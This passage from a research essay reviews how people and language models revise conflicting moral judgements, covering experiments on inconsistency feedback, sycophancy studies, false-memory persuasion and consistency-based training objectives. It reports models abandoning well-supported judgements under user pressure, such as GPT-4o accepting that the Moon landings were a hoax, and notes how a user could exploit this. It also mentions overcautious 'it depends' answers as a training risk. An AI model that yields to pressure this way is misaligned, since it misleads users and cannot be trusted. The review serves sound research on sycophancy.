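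In the first experiment, participants judged six short stories, the last of which was either Transplant or a story unrelated to morality. They then rated the principle on a slider that showed no numbers, among five unrelated statements that disguised the purpose. People who had just read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations. When participants rated it again about six hours later, the difference was 0.59 standard deviations, but the decrease was not statistically reliable.

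The second experiment added people who rated the principle only after the delay, so they had no earlier answer to repeat. Those who had read Transplant still agreed with the principle less than the control group did. Among these people, a randomly chosen member of the control group had a 0.67 probability of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who had read Transplant, where 0.5 would mean no effect. When people rated the principle immediately, the probability was 0.82.

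Horne and colleagues conclude that people revise their beliefs spontaneously when a dilemma reveals a conflict. The delayed groups are the best evidence for this, because a passing mood should have faded within six hours, and people who want to look consistent must remember what they are trying to be consistent with. But the evidence is thin, because each delayed group had fewer than 30 people and about two thirds of the participants in both experiments did not return for the second part. Those who dropped out had rated the principle much as the others had, so selective dropout is less likely but still possible.

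Participants may instead have changed how they understood the principle, with no change in their values. "Whatever means necessary" may not bring murder to mind until somebody describes a surgeon who kills for organs. Participants may always have rejected killing one healthy person to save others, and the dilemma may have shown them that the principle would permit it. Horne and colleagues mention the possibility of a weaker reading but think it plausible that people had killing in mind from the start. An experimenter could test this by stating the principle with the killing spelled out and seeing whether the dilemma still lowers agreement.

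Even so, the experiment comes closer than most to showing carry-over, because the belief that changed was general and stayed changed for an afternoon. Horne and colleagues did not run the more informative test of whether the same people also judged a new case differently, such as whether a captain may throw one passenger overboard to keep a lifeboat afloat.

### Change over weeks and months

Moral judgements drift even when nobody challenges them, so any claim about lasting revision needs a baseline. When people rate the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, the two sets of ratings correlate at around 0.66. That correlation is fairly strong, but many people could still have changed their ratings without any intervention. A study that follows only people who received feedback will therefore find changes whether or not the feedback worked.

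The best-known attempt to produce lasting change began at Michigan State University in the 1960s, when the psychologist Milton Rokeach asked students to rank a list of values that included freedom and equality. He then showed them how other students had ranked the list, with freedom near the top and equality well below it, and suggested that these students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. The participants compared this with their own rankings. Months later, they ranked equality higher than a control group did and responded more often to a letter inviting them to join a civil rights organisation. Rokeach called the procedure value self-confrontation and attributed the change to students' dissatisfaction with the contradiction they had found in themselves.

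But the students encountered more than a contradiction. They also reviewed their own rankings, learned what their peers thought, and heard a professor's unflattering interpretation, any of which could have changed their minds. The interpretation also made it clear which value should change, since nobody who heard it would think the remedy was to care less about freedom. Inconsistency feedback as defined here doesn't specify which value should change. To attribute the effect to the contradiction itself, we would need groups that received each part separately. Later researchers also doubted that the effects last as long as Rokeach believed.

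In studies of children, incoherence among a child's values tends to come before a change in those values. We would expect this if incoherence makes values more likely to change. But a child who fills in a questionnaire carelessly will also look incoherent at first and seem to have changed by the next year, so the timing alone does not show that incoherence causes the change.

A university course gives people much more time to think than an online experiment. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students through an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and compared them with 62 students who did not take it. At the start and end of the semester, the students judged matters such as eating meat, abortion and reparations for slavery on a seven-point scale. They also rated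 how much each judgement relied on intuition or emotion, and how much on deliberation or analysis.

The philosophy students' views changed by about a quarter of a point more than the control group's, and their judgements were more likely to reverse. They also reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition. Only the reduced reliance on intuition predicted which judgements changed, while greater deliberation was associated with greater confidence.

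Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change moral views mainly by making people distrust their intuitions. But the link they found is very weak: a one-point drop in how much a judgement rested on intuition went with only about 0.04 points more change in the judgement. The measure also depends on people knowing what their judgements rest on, which is doubtful if much moral thinking is unconscious. And the course did more than expose contradictions, since students read arguments on both sides of each controversy. The study is evidence that a semester of moral philosophy can change views, but it provides little evidence of how this happens.

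Researchers have paid particular attention to meat-eating because many people who would never harm a dog eat pigs, and because beliefs about meat affect what people do every day. Horne, Rottman and Lawrence studied this conflict in *Can coherence-based interventions change dogged moral beliefs about meat-eating?* (2021), using internet memes that point out the moral similarities of pigs and dogs. They had a good reason to choose this topic, since a method that weakens agreement with an abstract principle may not work on a belief that supports a daily habit.

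Some evidence suggests that habits of this kind can shift. In two studies reported in *Food for Thought* (2020), people took part in a dialogue about the moral conflict over meat. Afterwards they evaluated meat differently and were less willing to eat it, apparently because they relied less on excuses for avoiding the moral question. Kumar and May describe a study that used dining hall records to measure behaviour. College students who had studied an argument for vegetarianism bought more meatless meals over the following weeks than students who had studied an argument for giving to charity. The effect was small, but a later study replicated it. The argument started from a principle about causing pain without good reason, so it was not a pure case of inconsistency feedback, and the students knew which conclusion it supported.

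### Intuition, reasoning or coherence?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people might become more consistent without noticing a conflict, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning.

Jonathan Haidt's 2001 social intuitionist model gives conscious reasoning a small role in moral judgement. People feel at once that an act is wrong and look for reasons afterwards, mostly to persuade others. His main evidence was moral dumbfounding, in which people condemn harmless but taboo acts, such as a kiss between siblings, and continue to do so when they can't say why. The model allows judgements to change, since another person's words may prompt a new intuition. Private reflection can too, though Haidt thought this was rare.

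On this view, an order effect could be a spillover of feeling, in which people are still horrified at the thought of pushing a man to his death when they consider Switch, so turning the train feels worse. But a spillover should affect everyone, whereas in Lombrozo's experiment only people with more consequentialist commitments changed their judgements when they saw both cases. A spillover should also fade, but the effect Horne and colleagues found was still present after six hours.

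Kumar and May add that dumbfounding doesn't show an absence of reasoning. People may have inferred that incest is risky even though the story says no harm followed, or they may have already given their reason (incest is wrong) and have no deeper one. Experiments in which a bad smell seemed to make moral judgements harsher have not held up well either, and a review that included unpublished studies put the effect close to zero. Haidt's emphasis on the role of other people in changing moral judgements looks sounder. Megan Phelps-Roper left the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American church known for its hateful pickets, after strangers on Twitter pointed out inconsistencies in its doctrine. By her account, she needed both their arguments and their friendliness.

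Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give inconsistency a more central place. Their example is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while the Nazis were hunting him. The mother decided the family had to surrender him, because the Nazis would kill them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked her what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. She could find no relevant difference between the two young men, and the family hid Jan.

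*Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) breaks their account into five steps and applies it to an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people believe we must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins our clothes, but also that we may buy luxuries when the money could save a starving child abroad.

1. Fast, intuitive thinking delivers both judgements.
2. Slower, deliberate thinking registers that the cases are alike and the judgements are not, and it proposes a difference, such as distance.
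3. If distance does not matter intuitively, the person feels the inconsistency and wants to resolve it.
4. The person gives up the less tenable judgement or looks for another difference. Perhaps many people could help the starving child, but only one is near the pond.
5. A new case tests that difference. Singer puts other people around the pond, all doing nothing, and the process starts again.

The account explains why an argument may not move somebody until a vivid case makes them feel the conflict. It also allows a person to keep both judgements and defend the difference. But step 2 assumes that the person consciously notices the conflict, and in *Fallible but improvable* some people became more consistent without acknowledging one. They may have noticed it and not said so. If they did not notice it, then people can also become consistent without following these steps.

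Paulo accepts the account but thinks it covers too few moral problems. Most arise without a similar case to compare them with, and some dilemmas contain no inconsistency. For example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, and both choices were defensible. The account also gives the person a verdict but no rule. Paulo would add a step from common law, where a court decides a case by stating a ground that later courts can apply, limit or refine. Marius's mother might conclude that the duty to protect one's family does not extend to surrendering a fugitive to his killers.

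This last criticism matters most for carry-over, because if the mother has only changed her mind about Jan, we can't tell what she will do when a stranger from another country knocks. We can predict her answer if she has formed a rule, although the rule may be too broad.

In *Moral judgment as reasoning by constraint satisfaction* (2019), Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell propose that when people make moral judgements, their emotions, beliefs, values and principles all influence one another, in no fixed order, until they fit together, and that this happens at least partly below awareness. Psychologists call this process constraint satisfaction. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence*, a study of how people weigh evidence about a crime, explains that ideas that support each other strengthen each other, ideas that conflict weaken each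 other, and the system settles into its most coherent state.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a person agrees to degree 0.9 that the doctor may lie and to degree 0.4 that the lawyer may, and holds the view about the lawyer three times as firmly. Let *a* and *b* be the two degrees of agreement after revision, and suppose that they settle where this sum is smallest:

(*a* − 0.9)² + 3(*b* − 0.4)² + 3(*a* − *b*)².

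The first two terms grow as the person moves away from the original judgements, and the last grows with the difference between the two judgements. The minimum is at *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, so the judgement about the doctor moves by 0.3 and the firmer judgement about the lawyer by only 0.1. If the person sees a relevant difference between the cases, the last term disappears and the judgements return to 0.9 and 0.4. Real networks would be far larger, with principles, emotions and beliefs about causes all affecting the two judgements.

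If people revise their judgements through this kind of process, they should often bring two judgements closer without making them equal. That fits Lombrozo's participants, who moderated their ratings but mostly still distinguished the cases, and the 17% of differences in *Fallible but improvable* that shrank without disappearing.

A drawback of mutual constraint is that people can revise their beliefs about the facts as easily as their values. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* describes how, in Holyoak and Powell's framework, people who have reached a moral judgement then revise their beliefs, emotions and view of what somebody intended to fit it. A person who sees the conflict between loving dogs and eating pigs might restore coherence by no longer eating pigs, or by deciding that pigs on factory farms don't suffer much. This flexibility is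 also a weakness of the theory, because it can accommodate almost any change after the event. The theory makes a risky prediction only if researchers measure beforehand how firmly people hold each belief.

### How a revision can be an inference without being conscious

By Kumar and May's definition, people can reason their way to a new judgement without knowing it. They define reasoning as rule-governed inference from some beliefs to others, which doesn't require awareness. This excludes processes such as the early stages of vision, which don't start from beliefs. Much everyday inference happens without awareness. For example, when we hear that a colleague's car is outside, we expect to find the colleague in the office without rehearsing the premises.

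In the calculation about the doctor and the lawyer, small adjustments could reach the minimum without the person ever thinking "these two judgements conflict". The result still depends on how the judgements bear on each other, which distinguishes it from a change of mood. We can therefore test for unconscious inference by checking whether a revision depends on the content of the cases. If a counterexample lowers agreement with a principle, and an equally upsetting story that is compatible with the principle does not, then the change is probably an inference, whatever people say about it. The control group in Horne and colleagues' experiments finished with a story that had no moral content, so those experiments don't quite meet this standard, though the six-hour delay partly makes up for this.

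A person who feels pulled towards treating two cases alike may still need conscious reasoning to find a difference that would justify treating them differently. Such reasoning doesn't reliably favour one moral outlook. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This counts against the popular theory that reflection makes people more utilitarian.

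Over a longer period, conscious reasoning may also change the intuitions themselves. Lombrozo suggests that moral commitments can gradually change what people notice in a case and their immediate response to it. She cites research on people who gave up meat for moral reasons and came to feel disgust at the thought of eating it. Some of them may have already found meat unpleasant, which would have made the argument easier to accept. But if Lombrozo's explanation is right, a conclusion that someone first reached by slow reasoning can become an intuition after they have lived by it for long enough.

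## What happens when a model is told in conversation that its judgements conflict?

Telling a model in conversation that its judgements conflict can change its answers, sometimes a great deal, for as long as the remark stays in its context. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, whereas a person can live by a new conclusion until it becomes an intuition.

The remark affects the model's answer through a mechanism called attention. To compute each new word, the model compares the current position with every earlier word in the conversation and draws information from the relevant ones. Its earlier "yes" about the doctor and the user's word "conflict" can therefore both shift its answer about the lawyer.

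Even within a session, a model can rely only on what the context contains. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked in a separate copy of the conversation which item the model had picked. The answer changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed its pick on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects. The picks drifted unless the researchers wrote them into the context.

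Perhaps the models never picked a number, and each answer was a new guess that fitted the conversation so far. A secret number is also not a value, but a model that silently resolves the conflict about lying is in the same position. If it replies only "I see the problem", the context doesn't show which judgement it gave up, and it may give either answer to the next question.

### Ratings that follow an essay

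People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view they defended, especially if they think they chose to write the essay. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitude. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales and told it to give its "true perceptions" rather than base its answers on the essay.

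In the first study, with 50 essays of each type, ratings after a favourable essay were 2.16 standard deviations above the control group's, and ratings after a hostile essay were 1.80 below. The second study used 900 conversations. In some, the researchers told the model which type of essay to write. In others, they said it could "freely choose" but that one type would be more useful to them. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

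| Comparison | Ordered to write | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable essay against control | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Hostile essay against control | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| Favourable essay against hostile essay | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Comparing these effects with the far smaller ones found in people is misleading, because the measure divides each shift by the spread of ratings within a group. A group of people includes some who like Putin and some who detest him, whereas 150 runs of one model differ only by chance, so the same shift comes to more standard deviations for the model.

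Lehr and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, which they call a context window effect. A model continues text, and a text that has just praised Putin is likely to go on praising him. They argued that this could not explain why giving the model an apparent choice made the shift larger. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the quality of the essays, and found that better essays did not account for the larger shift.

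However, most of the shift occurred even without a choice. On the study's standardised scale, the gap between the two essay groups was 2.32 when the researchers offered a choice and 1.76, about three quarters as large, when they gave orders. Orders usually produce little change in people.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study with an essay that the user supplied. The ratings still moved towards the essay, even when the researchers sent the whole conversation as one block of text. A model that didn't write the essay can hardly be reconciling its attitude with its own act. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the choice experiment, but they point out that small changes of wording often have large effects on a model. This might explain the extra shift, though nobody has shown that it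 does. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answer that new data refute the criticism and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance.

The context explains most of the result and may explain the rest, because a model trained on human writing could have learned that people who choose a side tend to stand by it. The effect also does not appear in every set-up. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) simulated classic dissonance experiments with artificial agents, some of which had a psychological theory of attitude change built into how they made decisions. A minimal agent without such a theory showed no attitude change in any condition.

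The essays are a reason to suspect that what a model has already written in a conversation can affect how it responds to inconsistency feedback. If it has written three paragraphs defending the doctor's lie and one line about the lawyer, and then resolves the conflict in the doctor's favour, it may have done so because of those three paragraphs.

### Quoting a model's answers back to it

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to collect a model's real moral judgements, find two that conflict, and quote both back to it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, came closest, but the earlier answer they quoted was invented.

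The researchers gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm, to answer on a scale from 1 to 7. For seven of the models, they read the probability of each number from the first word of the reply, so the results concern answers given immediately. They then presented the dilemma again with a line such as "Note that your previous answer was X", where X was a position the model had not favoured. They gave no argument for X, and counted the model as persuaded if it now gave X a higher probability than it gave its usual answer.

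The false memory persuaded GPT-4o in 90% of trials, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 80% and Qwen-2.5 in 100%. When the researchers wrote instead that some people find position X reasonable, these rates fell to between 29% and 47%. The false memory persuaded the other five models, most of them newer, in only 12% to 42% of trials. Further tests showed that the effect came mainly from the word "your".

Giving inconsistency feedback in the natural way, by writing "your answer about the doctor was yes", also pushes the model towards yes. The feedback should quote both judgements in the same words, with the order reversed in half the conversations.

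The false memory also resembles the notes that some products save between sessions. Suppose a model decides that the doctor may not lie, and the product stores "your previous answer was no". In a new session, that note is an unexplained report of an answer the model would not otherwise give. In most trials, the newer models did not adopt the answer in such a report. A note that included the reason for the revision might work better.

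Wang and Koch also tested whether an adopted position would survive a counterargument. In seven of the models, between 26% and 47% of the positions survived, a result they compare to human commitment. But they presented the counterargument in a separate prompt that repeated the line about the previous answer, so the model had no earlier commitment to defend, and the same line was again pushing it toward the position.

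In another of their experiments, the models received an argument for a position on the other side of the scale. When that position was one or two steps from the model's own, the average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. At four steps or more, it moved only 7% to 24%. If models respond to inconsistency feedback similarly, conversation may remove small conflicts but only reduce large ones. When the experiment was repeated on a few factual questions, distance mostly had no such effect.

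### Why agreement is hard to interpret

A user who points out a conflict usually seems to want the model to change something. A sycophantic model will change a judgement to please the user, whether or not the conflict is real. This is slightly harder than giving in to an ordinary objection, because inconsistency feedback doesn't reveal which judgement the user dislikes. But the model can still accept that there is a conflict and drop whichever judgement is easier to give up.

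When a model is told that two of its judgements conflict, it may abandon the sounder one because that one is easier to give up. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) led models into contradictions about elementary facts. In one conversation, they pressed GPT-4o into admitting that its convictions were statistical products of its training and not real knowledge. They then argued that it could not be sure the Moon landings happened. GPT-4o could have withdrawn the admission and kept its belief in the landings. Instead, it said it was reasonable to accept the user's claim that they were a hoax.

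Every model tested in October 2025 eventually gave way. Their successors, tested in February 2026, more often identified the premise behind the contradiction and rejected it, but they too eventually gave way to philosophical arguments about their training. The test was hard to pass, since the user tried 20 strategies in a row, one failure in five runs counted, and suspending judgement counted as much as asserting the falsehood. Still, the models gave up a fact they had good evidence for rather than an admission they had little evidence for. A user could exploit the same weakness in moral questions by first getting a model to accept that professionals must never deceive anyone, then using that principle to argue against a defensible exception.

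Models do not yield equally to everything. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 claims about health. Each challenge combined a source, from an anonymous Reddit user (1) to the World Health Organization (4), with a type of study, from a small pilot (1) to a large randomised trial (4). If *s*₀ is the model's first answer on a seven-point scale, *s*₁ its answer after the challenge, *a* the authority of the source and *e* the quality of the evidence, then its trust elasticity is

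TE = *d* · (*s*₁ − *s*₀) / (*a* · *e*),

where *d* is 1 or −1, whichever makes a move towards the challenge positive.

All four models moved little on clearly false claims, with average scores between 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. They moved more on claims that were exaggerated or too absolute, scoring above their own averages for false claims by 0.26 for Llama and Grok-3, 0.14 for Qwen and 0.12 for GPT-4o. Llama, the largest of the models with published weights, was thus the easiest to persuade. The models' internal uncertainty was only weakly correlated with how much they moved, with correlations of at most 0.19.

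Under this formula, a two-point move scores 2 if a Reddit user's pilot study prompted it, but only 0.125 if the World Health Organization cited a large trial. The average therefore mostly reflects how readily a model moves in response to weak evidence, and a model that sensibly waited for strong evidence would appear resistant to revision. Each model also wrote the claims used against it, so the four models did not face the same arguments. The formula is also hard to apply to value judgements, because no randomised trial can settle a question such as whether a doctor may lie.

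That last problem affects the most direct comparison of factual and moral questions. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, but gave no reasons. On factual questions, pressure towards the right answer corrected 40% of wrong answers, and pressure towards a wrong answer changed 32% of right answers to wrong ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Asking for a chain of thought made the models more compliant in both directions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

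The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because before any pressure the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time on two-option questions, about as often as random guessing would. If a model's judgements are unrelated to the key, the labels "good" and "bad" pressure are arbitrary relative to those judgements, and the two rates should be equal even if the model weighs every suggestion carefully.

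Choosing a model that rarely gives way to users can mean choosing one that also resists reliable sources, at least on factual questions. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how often models adopted an answer that conflicted with their own when the user suggested it and when a reliable source did. The suggested answer was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet.

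Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect, making models less responsive to reliable sources as well as to users. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy from open-weight models, the models also became worse at accepting corrections. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy occurs when a useful process fails and the model relies too heavily on a user's unsupported assertion. If they are right, a model that ignores groundless complaints of inconsistency may also ignore valid ones, and only a test with both kinds can show whether it does.

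### Four conditions to compare

An experiment has to record the model's judgements before anyone challenges them. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of models that judge images, explains that without an earlier answer, a researcher can't easily distinguish yielding to pressure from uncertainty or framing effects. After recording the first answers, the experimenter can randomly assign conversations to four conditions.

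| Condition | What the user writes next | What a change of judgement could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | The answers about the doctor and the lawyer conflict | The conflict, compliance or chance |
| False claim of conflict | Two answers that fit together conflict | Compliance or chance |
| Mere disagreement | The user disagrees with one of the answers | Compliance or chance, with no mention of conflict |
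| Request to answer again | Please answer both questions again | Chance, or a hint that something was wrong |

The last condition matters because a conflict can disappear without anyone mentioning it. Suppose the model first says yes about the doctor and no about the lawyer. If we draw two new answers from the original probabilities, both will be yes with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and both no with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the conflict disappears 42% of the time. In a real conversation, the earlier answers are still in the context and probably make the model more likely to repeat them, so the experimenter has to measure the rate. People also become more consistent when they simply judge the same cases again.

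The most informative control is a false claim of conflict. If models revise a judgement in 70% of conversations after a real conflict and in 60% after a false one, recognition of the conflict accounts for at most ten percentage points. The false pairs must resemble the real ones, or the models could tell them apart by superficial differences. In an easy false pair, the verdicts match, as when a model rejects both the lawyer's lie and the financial adviser's. In a harder one, the verdicts differ for a good reason, as when a model accepts lying to a patient with nothing left to decide but rejects lying to a patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy.

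Comparing how a model responds to a false claim of conflict with how it responds to mere disagreement shows whether mentioning a conflict has an effect of its own. A model might keep its judgement when a user only disagrees, but change it in response to any objection that sounds logical.

To make these comparisons, the experimenter must know whether two judgements conflict, which can be hard to determine, but not whether either judgement is correct. For example, they don't need to know whether doctors may lie. The scoring should also distinguish a model that keeps both judgements and names a relevant difference between the cases from one that only repeats its judgements.

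Another possible control is to tell the model that the user won't see its answers. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see their answers, the user's false claims influenced the models about as much as before. If the same holds for moral questions, this control will not remove the confound, and experimenters will still need to use false claims as a control.

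In a small informal test, three older models answered ten classic dilemmas three times each and received a strong counterargument after every answer. Only 11 of the 90 answers reversed, and eight of those came from three combinations of model and dilemma. The test included no weak counterarguments as a control, so the reversals could reflect either good arguments or a particular model's readiness to comply on a particular topic.

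### Does training make models harder to move?

A model may also fail to respond because of its later training, known as post-training, in which developers reward some answers over others. A common method rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(*βr*),

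where *r* is the reward for the answer and a larger *β* means a weaker penalty. Suppose "no" earns 0.1 more than "yes" on the question about the lawyer. With *β* = 10, the probability of yes falls from 0.4 to about 0.20. With *β* = 50, it falls to about 0.004. A slight preference among the raters has become near certainty.

If a remark in conversation multiplied the odds that a model answers yes by ten, it would raise a probability of 0.4 to 0.87, but a probability of 0.004 only to about 0.04. The model would have responded equally to the remark in both cases, but in the second we would rarely see its answer change.

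Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found a more serious loss. They trained copies of three models towards one side of six cultural values, for example towards individualism and away from collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions. At first, the models could answer from either side when the researchers described it and told them to follow it. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whichever one the researchers requested, even on topics left out of the training. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to follow the requested side lasted longer but eventually declined too.

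Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the opposing value, not because they refused. This could also block inconsistency feedback, because a model that can't recognise what mercy would recommend for the lawyer's client can't see that its verdict on the doctor rested on mercy. Dierking and colleagues restored much of the ability by training the models only to recognise which answer matched which value. The models mostly kept the default views they had acquired, so a model can apparently have firm views and still understand a challenge to them.

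The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of commercial models combine many aims. Following an instruction to adopt a view is also different from revising a judgement because of a conflict. Wang and Koch found that newer models were harder to persuade with a false memory but accepted arguments for positions further from their own than older models did, so their results don't suggest that newer models are simply more rigid.

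## How can inconsistency become a training signal, and which judgement gives way?

For a conflict between a model's answers to change its weights, a developer has to express the conflict as a number that gradient descent can lower. Ordinary training has no such number, because it scores each answer alone. *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (Pres and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that agrees with one user who suggests that the flavouring MSG is harmful and with another who suggests that it is safe. Each reply may score well on its own, although the two conflict.

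### Scoring several answers together

Training by imitation looks for the weights that maximise

Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the approved answer to a question *x* and *p* is the probability the model gives it. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of expected rewards instead. Either sum has one term per question, so neither depends on how the answers to two questions fit together.

Pres and colleagues add a consistency function *φ*, which takes several questions and the model's answers. In its simplest form, *φ* is −1 if the answers clash, meaning that a test *R* on the questions holds but a test *S* on the answers fails, and 0 otherwise. For the doctor and the lawyer, *R* could be "the two lies are morally alike" and *S* "the two verdicts match". If the cases differ in a relevant way, *R* is false, and the model is not penalised for judging them differently.

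Somebody still has to decide whether *R* holds. Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have only moved the difficulty, and reply that checking whether answers are consistent is usually easier than specifying the right ones, and that language models can do the checking on a large scale. Their reply is convincing for MSG but less so for the doctor and the lawyer, since models have done worse than people at identifying what is morally relevant.

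Let *J* be the ordinary training objective and E[*φ*] the average value of *φ* over the model's answers. A developer can impose consistency as a hard constraint or a soft one:

- Hard: maximise *J*, subject to E[*φ*] = 0.
- Soft: maximise *J* + *λ* · E[*φ*], where *λ* sets the cost of a clash.

The hard version allows no clashes, but ordinary gradient descent can't enforce it. Pres and colleagues therefore apply it when the model answers, using a program that discards any answers that clash and draws new ones. This makes the output consistent but leaves the weights unchanged. The soft version can change the weights, because a slightly lower rate of clashes gives a slightly higher score.

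The formula has to keep the ordinary objective because a model could avoid contradicting itself by answering "it depends" to every moral question. Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency alone could produce overcautious answers like this.

### The less certain judgement moves

Let *p*₁ = 0.9 be the probability that the model permits the doctor's lie and *p*₂ = 0.4 the probability that it permits the lawyer's. A simple penalty for the conflict is

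*L* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The formula treats the two judgements alike, so we might expect them to meet halfway, at 0.65. They don't, because training acts on the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the relevant score is the log-odds, *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). When *z* changes a little, *p* changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the doctor and 0.24 for the lawyer. If we treat the two log-odds as independent, the gradients are

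∂*L*/∂*z*₁ = 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂) · *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09

∂*L*/∂*z*₂ = −2(*p*₁ − *p*₂) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) = −2 × 0.5 × 0.24 = −0.24.

A step of size 1 subtracts each gradient from its log-odds. The doctor's log-odds fall from 2.20 to 2.11, and the probability from 0.90 to about 0.89. The lawyer's log-odds rise from −0.41 to −0.17, and the probability from 0.40 to about 0.46. The lawyer's probability has moved about seven times as far as the doctor's. If we keep taking small steps, the two probabilities meet at about 0.78, and the model usually permits both lies.

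The judgement closer to 50% moves more, whichever one is right. The calculation used no facts about doctors, lawyers or lying. If the model had started at 0.6 for the doctor and 0.1 for the lawyer, the gap and the penalty would have been the same, but the probabilities would have met at about 0.22, and the model would usually have forbidden both lies.

This rule can be reasonable. People also seem to adjust the judgement they hold less firmly, and if a model's confidence reflects how well supported a judgement is, the less confident one should give way. But a probability can be extreme for other reasons. As the earlier calculation about post-training showed, a slight preference among raters can push the lawyer probability from 0.4 down to 0.004. The lawyer judgement then hardly moves, and the two probabilities meet below 0.01. A slight preference about lawyers would thus make the model condemn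 a doctor's lie that it used to permit nine times in ten.

The two log-odds aren't independent either, because both depend on the same weights. Suppose that half of any direct change to one log-odds is also added to the other. The same training step then changes the doctor's log-odds by −0.09 + 0.5 × 0.24 = +0.03, and the lawyer's by 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.09 = +0.195. The model becomes more permissive about both lies, even though the penalty's direct effect is to lower the doctor's probability. How much the step affects cases outside the training is a separate problem.

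A developer can also hold one judgement fixed. If the doctor's probability stays at 0.9, the lawyer's rises to 0.9, and if the lawyer's stays at 0.4, the doctor's falls to 0.4. Pres and colleagues describe one-sided updates that alternate which answer is held fixed. With small steps and this penalty, both probabilities again end near 0.78. Holding the same judgement fixed throughout turns the feedback into an ordinary correction, which may be the better choice if the developer has good grounds for trusting that judgement.

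When training applies the consistency function that gives 0 or −1 to sampled answers, it also pushes the model towards certainty. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the answers clash 58% of the time. If both probabilities were 0.78, the model would treat the two cases identically, but separately drawn answers would still clash 34% of the time. Training therefore keeps pushing after the probabilities agree, until they are both close to 0 or both close to 1, so a model that was reasonably unsure about both lies would become sure about them.

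### Choosing a consistent set first

Pres and colleagues' third approach is to find the consistent pattern of answers closest to the model's present one, then train the model towards it. The simplest way to do this is to draw many pairs of answers, discard the pairs that clash, and train on the rest. As calculated earlier, 36% of pairs permit both lies and 6% forbid both, so 86% of the remaining pairs permit both. A model that learned these answers perfectly would permit each lie with probability 0.86. A second round would raise this to 0.97.

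| Method | Probability of permitting the doctor's lie | Probability of permitting the lawyer's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Squared penalty, both free to move | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Squared penalty, doctor held fixed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Squared penalty, lawyer held fixed | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Discarding clashing pairs, one round | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Discarding clashing pairs, two rounds | 0.97 | 0.97 |

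All five procedures start from the same conflict and remove the gap between the probabilities, but one produces a model that leans towards judging both lies wrong, while the other four produce models that judge them acceptable.

With hundreds of judgements, repairing one conflict can create another, so a developer needs a way to search for a set that fits together. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, made an early attempt modelled on reflective equilibrium. They began by asking how a language model comes to have inconsistent beliefs, and found that it can learn them from people whose own beliefs are perfectly consistent.

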